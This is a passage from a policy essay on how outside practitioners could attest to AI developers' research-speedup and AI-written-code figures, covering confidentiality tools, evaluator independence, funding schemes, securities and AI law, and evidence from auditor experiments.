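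A regulator has no such conflict and could also compare several developers' reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend full reports for boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would then rely on the regulator as well as the practitioner, and the regulator would need enough technical staff to notice problems.

The public version needs to state the claim, the criteria, the dates and the conclusion. It should also list the kinds of evidence withheld and say whether the conclusion depends on them, as METR did. A ban on publishing results from internal-only models, like the one in Transluce's agreement, would work poorly for productivity claims. Newer unreleased models raised Anthropic's acceleration estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so a practitioner under that ban could have published only the outdated estimate.

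### Ranges instead of exact figures

A developer can sometimes protect a secret by publishing a range instead of an exact figure. Suppose a company is known to spend $10 billion a quarter on computing, and 24% of that goes to research experiments. If the company published the exact share, rivals could work out that its experiments cost $2.4 billion. With a published range of 20% to 30%, they would know only that the cost was between $2 billion and $3 billion.

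The practitioner can check the exact figure privately and attest that it falls within a range. But the developer has to fix the ranges in advance, or it could choose whichever sounded best. For example, a speedup of 1.95 is both "between 1 and 2" and "between 1.9 and 3", but only the first range makes the speedup sound comfortably below a threshold of 2.

Publishing a range instead of an exact figure loses the least information when the figure is already uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so "between 1.5 and 3" would have left out little that readers could rely on. Ranges are less useful for deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold that falls within the range. They also keep less secret when they are published repeatedly. If the share of compute used for experiments moved from the 20–30% range to the 30–40% range, rivals could infer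 that the share had recently been close to 30%, unless it had risen suddenly.

### Cryptographic checks

Cryptography can let a developer prove something about a record without publishing it. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. Anyone who has the file can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or produce a different file that matches it. If a developer gave a practitioner the fingerprints of its benchmark scores and session logs every night, the practitioner could check records produced months later against them and detect any changes.

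The developer can also combine fingerprints to keep later checks small. It hashes each of 40,000 merged changes, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains. To prove that a particular change was in the list, it needs to supply only 16 other fingerprints, because doubling 16 times gives 65,536, enough to cover 40,000. At 32 bytes each, that is 512 bytes per change, and the developer reveals nothing readable about the other 39,999. The practitioner would still need another source to show that the list was complete.

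A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show the practitioner that a calculation on hidden records gives a stated result. For example, the developer could prove that 8 million of the 10 million lines in its fingerprinted list carry an AI label, without revealing any line. But the proof would be valid even if the labels were wrong.

Proving that a model wrote the code is harder. The server that runs the model could add a digital signature to everything the model produces, and the practitioner could match signed output to merged lines. But an engineer who wrote a function by hand and had an agent copy it would still get a valid signature. The developer also controls the server and could use it to sign human work. Preventing that would require chips that certify what software they ran, using keys the developer can't extract. Brundage and colleagues include such hardware checks only at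 AAL-4.

Nightly fingerprints need no new technology, and a developer could start making them immediately. They would be most useful for future baselines, because a fingerprint made today can't show whether someone had already altered a record from 2024.

### The auditor's own security

A developer that shares its secrets with a practitioner also has to trust the practitioner's computer security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, a month after METR published an account of how it protects confidential information, attackers stole a key that it used to run publicly available models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access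 to sensitive information. It still treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of outsiders who have access. If each of four assessors had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year (an invented figure), and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such leak that year would be about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). An assessor that works for several developers is also a more attractive target than its size suggests, because one break-in could expose all of them.

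Working on the developer's premises and equipment reduces this risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen it. But the practitioner must keep a file detailed enough for an experienced outsider to understand the work and the conclusion. If the only copy is on the developer's machines, the developer could delete or change the evidence for a report it disliked. The practitioner could take away cryptographic fingerprints of the file, which would expose any change but not restore a deleted document. It would be safer to leave an encrypted copy with a third party and give only the practitioner the key, so that a thief would need to break into two organisations to read it.

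## Who would be independent enough to attest, and who should pay?

A practitioner with access to every record could still write an unreliable report if it had a reason to please the developer. Auditors have long had this problem because the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the accounting profession's international code of ethics, groups the reasons an auditor might want to please a client into five threats to independence.

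| Threat | Meaning | How it could arise with a productivity figure | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The practitioner gains or loses by the result | It owns shares in the developer or can't afford to lose the fee | No shares, and no fee that depends on the result |
| Self-review | The practitioner checks its own earlier work | It designed the software that labels AI-written code | The firm turns down one of the two jobs |
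| Advocacy | The practitioner promotes the client's interests | It sells the developer's models to other companies | No promoting the client's shares or arguing its case in court |
| Familiarity | The practitioner is too close to the client to be sceptical | Friends or former colleagues work there | No close relatives in key positions, and rotation of senior staff |
| Intimidation | Pressure stops the practitioner from being objective | The developer threatens to cut off access | Someone outside the team reviews the work, or the firm resigns |

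Under the code, a practitioner must also appear independent to a reasonable and informed outsider. Someone who audits a sibling's department may be honest, but readers cannot check that.

If one listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, an accountant from outside the firm has to review the audit, and after five such years the firm normally has to step down. A lead partner can serve a listed client for seven years and then has to stay away for five. The rules are looser for other assurance engagements, which would include one on a productivity figure. A specialist firm that worked only for AI developers would struggle to meet the 15% limit, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees and only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

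### METR's ties to the companies it assesses

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies, so it has no fees from them to lose. It also can't take gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. An August 2026 funding report in METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments.

METR accepts significant quantities of free tokens from developers and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens used to test the supplier's own model are part of the access that the test requires. The threat to METR's independence comes from the tokens it uses for other work, because they save it money that it would not want to lose. METR could remove most of this threat by paying the normal price for all tokens except those it uses to test the supplier's models.

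METR's dependence on future access is harder to remove. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that its work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the design of the exercise. One result was a "silent exit" option for participating companies. If a company can leave quietly, readers can't tell whether it left because of an unwelcome finding.

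In its October assessment, METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. IESBA's code requires accounting firms to make staff report job negotiations with a client, so that the firm can take them off the team or have someone else review their work. Declining the offer ended the person's financial interest in it, and METR deserves credit for telling readers. But so few people can do this work that a developer will often want to hire the people who assess it, and an assessor who hopes for an offer but hasn't discussed one has no negotiations to report.

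METR also faces a mild self-review threat. It prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea, including the Anthropic policy that contains the R&D threshold. METR gains nothing if Anthropic stays below the threshold, but it may be slower to conclude that the whole approach is unsound than a reviewer who had no part in developing it.

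### The case against METR as a check

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company embed outside evaluators, such as METR. His precedent was the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered that METR could not do this job because it lacks independence, staff and authority.

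Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to stand aside, and might also have to if their boss had done so, since a boss controls the accountant's career. Gyges thinks that under these accounting rules METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

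Gyges also traces financial links between METR and Anthropic's investors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI non-profits, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off, and it also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR but concedes there is no proof.

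METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. Gyges argues that METR's staff know they can lose their place inside Anthropic if they "don't play nice", whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

The staffing objection is weak against a narrow attestation, because auditors work from samples and are far fewer than the people they audit. Repeating METR's 28-person-week autumn assessment every quarter at five developers would take 560 person-weeks a year, or about twelve full-time people, and METR lists 25 technical staff. But Amodei was proposing continuous supervision of companies' safety practices, and METR does look too small for that.

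The funding chain threatens independence less than a direct fee would. The RAND grant equals about a seventh of the commitments METR reported in August, and Gyges has no evidence that any donor tried to influence a finding. Still, a donor with a stake in Anthropic could gain or lose from a METR report, so readers should know about the stake.

METR's record is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. A captured evaluator would probably not have published the criticisms in METR's May review, or those in its November review, which came out after Gyges wrote. But both times METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. We don't yet know whether METR would contradict Anthropic on that point if it might lose its access by doing so.

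Another reply is that METR never claimed to be an auditor, so the bank comparison is Amodei's mistake. Cotra (2026) takes a similar line in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, though in a personal capacity and not in answer to Gyges. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that the science of risk doesn't have to rest on opaque judgement.

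An evaluator's friendships would matter much less if readers could follow the evidence themselves. Anthropic's redactions mostly prevented that in the autumn assessment, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on the questions where its independence was open to doubt. Gyges is right that METR would fail an accountant's test of independence and has no power over Anthropic, but METR's reviews still gave the public facts it would not otherwise have had.

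### A paid evaluator that is also a customer

Accenture, the consulting firm, has the opposite profile. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that tests models and safeguards and assesses alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code.

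Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial condition. Even if Anthropic's entire billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But its subsidiary Faculty is much smaller, and Faculty's managers would have far more to lose than the parent company.

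The greater threat comes from what Accenture sells. Nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with Accenture. The two companies formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large corporate customers, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. A finding that Claude makes engineers several times as productive would help that group win customers. Accountants may buy a client's products on ordinary terms, but IESBA's code bars an audit firm from a close business relationship with an audit client unless it is insignificant. A joint business group would be hard to call insignificant. Keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from Accenture's sales staff would protect secrets, but the firm would still profit from a high productivity figure.

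Accenture might be a reasonable choice for red-teaming, where others can fairly easily reproduce a safeguard failure, but it would be a poor choice for attesting to a productivity figure.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks funding should come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture itself because neither yet exists. Direct payment doesn't have to compromise an evaluator, and clients have paid accountants directly for more than a century. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends fair pay for evaluators. Apollo charges market rates, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes staff off the work if they have a financial interest in a developer. These rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but evaluators still want to be hired again.

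### Accounting firms and governments

An accounting firm has safeguards and skills that METR and Accenture's evaluators lack. It already records employees' shareholdings and relatives' jobs, and a partner who signs a careless opinion can be sued or lose their licence. Its staff also know how to sample and document evidence, which is much of the work of checking a count of AI-written code.

They cover much less of a capability index. A firm could fill the gap by hiring researchers as experts, but many qualified people have worked at a developer, hope to, or have friends there. A firm that hired METR's staff would bring METR's ties to developers into the engagement.

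Large accounting firms also have commercial ties to AI developers. Under an alliance with Anthropic, PwC will roll out Claude Code, starting with its US teams, and train and certify 30,000 of its staff on Claude. PwC would have much the same conflict of interest as Accenture. If PwC's main competitors made similar deals with each leading developer, all of the biggest firms would have conflicts, and a medium-sized firm with no AI alliance might be the better choice.

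A government body doesn't need fees from developers, can protect secrets, and doesn't risk losing a client. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models. But governments also buy AI and want AI companies to invest in their countries. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is working with Anthropic on an AI project for public services. Officials could feel pressure not to embarrass a partner that their minister had praised.

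National audit offices offer a partial answer, because they have to criticise the governments that fund them. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term and reports to Congress, and the head of Britain's National Audit Office serves one 10-year term and reports to Parliament. A public AI auditor could copy both features, though it would still have to compete with developers' salaries for staff.

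The candidates aren't fully independent of one another either. The AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. If either body reviewed METR's work, it would be judging an organisation it had chosen to support.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how pay affects auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes research conducted with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, where certain plants had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

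The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants again. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
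- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also ran back-checks in the group that kept the old system, to measure how much its auditors underreported pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many wrote down a convenient number instead of measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings wrongly showed a plant as complying.

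Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Those who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

In a later survey, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

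The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the same plants got nearly all of them together. Either random assignment or back-checks might have done little without the other.

### A market with a handful of clients

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors. Suppose there are five AI developers and four qualified practitioners, two of whom have commercial ties to the developer being audited. A random draw would have to choose between the other two, and the developer could build relationships with both.

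Even in so small a market, random assignment would prevent a practitioner from improving its chances of being chosen next year by writing a favorable report this year. A fixed, non-renewable term would have the same effect without needing a large pool. Under either arrangement, a practitioner could still hope for consulting work from the developer, and its staff could hope for jobs there, so both arrangements would need a waiting period before anyone on the team could work for the developer.

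Back-checks would carry over well to some metrics. A second practitioner could re-examine a random 40 of the 400 merged changes in the code example. If the first practitioner had got 10% of the 400 verdicts wrong, the sample would have about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9^40) of including at least one of those errors. The second practitioner would need the same session logs, so the developer would have to give another outsider access.

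An engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring the chimney again, but there is no equivalent check for the claim that AI caused most of an acceleration. A second expert who disagreed would only be offering another opinion. Paying experts for accuracy would even do harm here, because they would learn to guess what the back-checker would say.

Gujarat's plants always wanted low pollution readings, but a developer could have reasons to overstate or understate a speedup, so a back-checker would have to look for errors in both directions.

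The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI developers, because it depended on a regulator that could punish plants, and no comparable penalty follows from a high or low speedup. The finding about auditors is more relevant. Even good auditors gave inaccurate readings when their clients chose and paid them, so METR's professionalism, which Gyges also acknowledges, is not enough of a safeguard by itself.

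### Who should choose and who should pay

The choice of practitioner and the source of the money are separate questions, and existing arrangements combine them in different ways.

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire, as with Accenture | The developer's managers | The developer | The practitioner wants to be hired again |
| Board appointment | Independent directors or trustees | The developer | The board may share the managers' hopes for the company |
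| Donations, as with METR | The evaluator and the developer agree | Donors | The developer can end access, and donors may have stakes |
| Industry pool | An independent administrator | All developers, by a formula | A developer can leave if the law doesn't compel it to stay |
| Public appointment | A government body | Taxpayers or a levy | Governments have their own interests in AI |

Funding attestation through donations means the developer doesn't pay its own examiner, but it can still influence who does the work by refusing to cooperate. Having the board appoint the practitioner takes that choice away from management, though the developer still pays. Listed companies in the United States already have to let a committee of independent directors hire and oversee their financial auditors. An AI developer could adopt the same arrangement straight away. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust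 could appoint the practitioner, set the fee and receive the report before management did.

An industry pool comes closest to the Gujarat design. Developers would pay in advance under a formula based on, for example, their computing spending. The pool's administrator would set the fees, appoint practitioners for fixed terms, and reserve part of the money for back-checks. A developer could object to a practitioner only on grounds listed beforehand, such as ownership by a competitor. To stop a developer from leaving after a bad report, the agreement could require two years' public notice of withdrawal.

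AI developers can afford attestation. If each engagement cost $2 million, five developers would need $10 million a year, plus perhaps $2 million for back-checks. Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter is about 800 times that. US public companies already fund the PCAOB through a fee that rises with their market value, although the law requires them to pay it.

A pool is the best of these schemes for developers acting voluntarily, but competitors must agree to set one up. Until they do, having the board appoint the practitioner for a single fixed term would be clearly better than direct hire. Donor-funded groups like METR should continue alongside either scheme, because they can investigate questions that no practitioner could sign an opinion on.

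### Inspecting the auditors

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects other auditors of listed companies at least once every three years. Its inspectors look at audits of companies' accounts, so they would not normally examine a voluntary report on AI-written code. The US accounting profession's own peer reviews do cover attestation work, usually every three years. However, the reviewer is typically another accountant, who could judge the sampling but might not notice that a practitioner had misunderstood a benchmark.

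Neither system covers METR or other research groups. Evaluators have begun to write their own rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the standard. In its hypothetical example, an evaluator is reviewing a company his sister helped found when she offers him a job at four times his salary. By Bak-Coleman's reading, the standard's employment check misses pending offers, recent employment and past consulting. The standard is also lenient about family and friends, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

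The forum could close most of these gaps by copying accountants' rules on job negotiations and relatives. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage over evaluators. Stricter rules for evaluators can't fix this, because the developer controls the access. The developer would have to give up that control, through a fixed term or a pool.

Research groups could accept outside rules without becoming accounting firms. In 2025 IESBA published ethics standards for sustainability assurance that practitioners outside the accounting profession can also use, and it could do the same for AI. Gyges suggests a quicker option, in which METR hires an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The review would cost little relative to METR's budget, and it would give people a list of facts to consult instead of arguing about friendships.

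An inspector should test candidate attesters for competence as well as independence. One cheap method is to build an artificial code repository with session logs, plant a known number of false authorship labels in it, and ask each candidate to attest to the share of code written by AI. The inspector would know the right answer, and no developer would have to reveal a secret. A similar exercise for capability trends could leave out a weak model and include a few wrong dates. If the scores were published, a board or a pool could see which accounting firms knew enough about AI research and which research groups knew enough about auditing.

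## Who could require attestation, and would it help?

No law yet requires AI developers to have their research productivity metrics attested. Pressure to do so could come from investors and the banks that sell them shares, from AI safety laws, or from pledges among developers.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the American public. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. Anthropic filed its first version on October 26, 2026, and changed what it told investors about the speed of its research twice in the next fifteen days.

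In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. It also warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for a doubling of progress due to AI. Anthropic based this last warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

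On November 10 Anthropic went further, writing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this wording and compares the three versions. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two judgements can both be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

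The determination contains no number for a practitioner to check. Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A practitioner could examine only how staff reached the decision. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about the filing, does give a figure in its headline, putting Claude's share of its own code at 90%. An investor who saw only the headline couldn't tell whether it referred to all code or only to merged code.

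Investors have good reason to want better information. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to Rijo, Anthropic has also signed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The return on that spending depends partly on how fast the research goes.

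The SEC doesn't vouch for the claims in a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

### The audit and the comfort letter

Anthropic's financial auditor doesn't vouch for the speedup either. An audit opinion covers the annual financial statements and their notes, but Anthropic's statements about acceleration are in the prospectus's risk factors. The opinion also doesn't cover some of the accounts. For example, the third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million comes from unaudited interim statements.

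The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, have a stronger motive to check. Anthropic's filing lists 22 of them, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Under the Securities Act of 1933, underwriters can be liable for a material misstatement or omission anywhere in a registration statement. They have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe there was none. They usually ask the company's auditor for a "comfort letter" to help document that investigation.

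The PCAOB's *AS 6101* governs these letters. Accountants may comment only on matters to which their professional expertise is substantially relevant. Because the work falls short of an audit, they can give at most negative assurance, as in a limited assurance engagement. A statistic from outside the accounts normally has to come from records subject to the company's controls over financial reporting. The standard gives the floor area of a company's buildings and its backlog of orders as examples of figures that usually fail this test. A count of merged lines comes from engineering systems, so it would fail too.

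The table applies these rules to five claims that a developer might put in a prospectus.

| Claim | Annual audit | Comfort letter |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending last year | Covered | Refers to the audit |
| Revenue last quarter | Not covered | Negative assurance, if the auditor has reviewed the interim accounts |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Covers the totals it comes from, but not the ratio | Can compare the ratio with accounting records |
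| AI wrote 80% of merged code | Not covered | Normally no comment |
| Progress has doubled because of AI | Not covered | No comment |

The letter doesn't mention the last two, but an underwriter shouldn't take that omission as reassurance. PCAOB's *AS 6101 ARM Amendment* tells accountants not to write that nothing else of interest to the underwriter came to their attention, because they can't know what an underwriter would find interesting. The public wouldn't benefit in any case, because companies don't file comfort letters with the SEC.

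Underwriters could ask for a separate agreed-upon procedures report instead. The Center for Audit Quality, or CAQ (2022), which represents auditors of US public companies, said in a comment letter to the PCAOB that underwriters request such reports on asset-backed securities, and that investors request attestation reports on environmental and social disclosures and on key performance indicators. A bank worried about the 80% claim could have a practitioner trace 400 merged changes back to their session logs, as in the earlier example. A list of factual findings about the doubling would be much less useful to the bank, because that claim depends on forecasts and a judgement about causes.

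### After the shares are sold

The underwriters of Anthropic's IPO lost most of their leverage when the sale closed. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares now trade on Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Ordinary shareholders have little power to demand attestation. Anthropic's co-founders hold a special class of share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, so a proposal they opposed would fail. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to demand attestation, because it generally chooses the directors who will make up a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust's power is also limited, since the founders and employees can together overrule it.

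Securities law still punishes listed companies for misleading investors, but it protects their forecasts from many private lawsuits if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. This protection doesn't apply to initial public offerings. A forecast of faster progress may therefore carry less legal risk in Anthropic's next annual report than it did in the prospectus, which weakens one motive to have it checked.

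### What the AI laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about compliance with the framework. A developer could well break this rule if it announced a progress speedup of 1.5 as evidence that its models were safe when its own records showed 2.5. If it inflated the figure to impress customers, it probably wouldn't break this law, because the claim wouldn't concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit in either case. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report incidents.

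Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor testing whether a developer follows its framework would need to examine a speedup figure only if part of the framework depended on it.

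Anthropic's R&D threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law. Unless a developer's compliance framework also includes such a threshold, an auditor could complete a compliance audit without asking how fast the developer's research was going.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to the subject. The code includes the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities signatories should consider when assessing the most serious risks, and in many cases it expects independent evaluators to test the model. However, testing what a model can do doesn't measure how much the company's research has sped up. A company's model could do well on research tasks even if a shortage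 of chips kept its research from moving much faster.

The code also asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached. A speedup would matter most for this estimate. A company that would reach the next tier in two years at its old pace would take one year if that pace doubled. A regulator could ask for the speedup figure used in such an estimate, the criteria for measuring it, and an independent report on the calculation.

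Lawmakers could apply the same idea more widely, without choosing an official metric, by requiring attestation of any productivity figure that a developer uses to justify a safety decision. This would cover a claim like "not yet by a factor of 2" and leave marketing claims to consumer and securities law.

### Pledges to slow down

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, as Chan and Huamani note. Voluntary pledges, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, give outsiders only as much access as the signatories allow.

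One such proposal would create a strong demand for attested speedup figures. In his September 12 essay, Dario Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and to accept embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Each company in such an agreement would want proof that its rivals were slowing down too.

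That proof would require common criteria, which don't exist. Suppose the companies agreed to keep progress below 1.5 times the old rate. METR estimated 1.9 using Anthropic's models alone, which would put Anthropic in breach, and 1.4 using models from all developers, which would put the industry as a whole within the limit. Every signatory would also want its figure to look low, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, so letting each company choose and pay its own practitioner would be a serious mistake.

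Anthropic's policy shows how a voluntary duty can fail to apply. It requires external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the R&D threshold. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met on the basis of future models, while treating Mythos 5.2 as below it. The company could therefore plausibly argue that a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2 wouldn't require external review.

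The policy's plans for after the threshold is crossed would still help a practitioner. Zinner describes an "eyes on everything" state in which Anthropic would record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. These records are meant for security, but they could also help establish who wrote a piece of code or how researchers spent their time.

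### How sustainability assurance was phased in

Sustainability reporting offers a model for introducing assurance gradually. Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, large listed companies began with limited assurance on their reports for 2024. The European Commission was due to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 2026 and, if it judged the step feasible, for reasonable assurance by October 2028.

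In a simplification package agreed in December 2025, the EU dropped the planned second step, reasonable assurance, and postponed the deadline for the limited assurance standards to July 2027. It also restricted the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Companies had complained about the cost of reporting, and the harder stage was easy to cut before anyone had started it.

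Meanwhile, the IAASB has issued an international standard, ISSA 5000, which covers both limited and reasonable assurance on sustainability information and applies to reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. A company can still voluntarily pay for reasonable assurance, the higher level.

AI developers could copy the gradual start but skip limited assurance for their headline figures, since many ordinary readers trust limited and reasonable assurance about equally. After a year of agreed-upon procedures, a count of AI-written code could go straight to reasonable assurance. Any law that adopted this sequence should set the date of the last step at the outset instead of leaving it to a feasibility review, which would give the companies a second chance to argue against it.

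The EU also had common reporting standards before it required assurance on the reports. If a law required attestation of speedup figures now, with no agreed criteria, each developer would receive a precise opinion on whatever it had decided to measure.

### Does voluntary assurance make reports better?

Studies of companies that chose to buy sustainability assurance provide modest evidence that it helps. The main difficulty is that these companies already differed from those that didn't buy it. Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009), in *Assurance on Sustainability Reports*, studied 2,113 companies in 31 countries and found that those with a greater need to appear credible were more likely to buy assurance.

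*Understanding and Contributing to the Enigma of CSR Assurance in the United States* (Casey and Grenier, 2015) found that companies with assurance could raise equity capital more cheaply and analysts forecast their earnings more accurately. Assurance may have caused some of this, but well-run companies might be both more likely to buy assurance and easier to forecast, in which case the assurance itself could have added little.

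Corrections are closer to what a reader of productivity figures would want. *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (Ballou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with assurance were more likely to restate figures they had already published, probably because someone had checked them rather than because their reporting was worse. An AI developer's first attestation might also lead it to correct its baseline, and a wrong baseline distorts every later multiple.

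### Are developers' numbers wrong in the first place?

If developers already report accurately, attestation will correct little. The best evidence that they do comes from benchmark scores. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with the score from its own runs. No difference was statistically significant. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5%.

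The comparison can't rule out mild exaggeration. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have added about four points to its score, and in some cases six, without failing the test. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's. One of the two lower scores, for Mistral's model, came from an outside evaluator because the company hadn't reported one. Excluding that score, the published scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point. That difference is compatible with complete honesty, but also with routine inflation of two or three points.

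Even if the scores are accurate, the finding doesn't carry over well to productivity metrics. Anyone with access to a public model can rerun a public benchmark, so a developer that inflated its score would soon be caught, but nobody outside Anthropic can recount its merged lines of code. Developers may report benchmark scores accurately because others can check them, which would be an argument for attestation.

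METR's reviews suggest that errors in productivity claims are likely to come from flawed surveys and misleading wording, as METR found at Anthropic, rather than from faulty arithmetic. An attestation that only recomputed the figures would miss such problems and would probably be a waste of money.

### Cost and delay

The fee is a weak objection. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a $2 million engagement would equal about sixteen minutes of sales. The time researchers would spend answering the practitioner's questions and the risk of a leak are greater concerns.

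Delay is a more serious problem. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its baseline in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, growing about 1.8-fold per quarter. If that trend continued and a practitioner took three months to sign an opinion on the figure of 8, the true multiple would be about 14 by the time anyone read the opinion. Claims made in words can go out of date even faster. An opinion on Anthropic's November 2 statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold would have been out of date after eight days.

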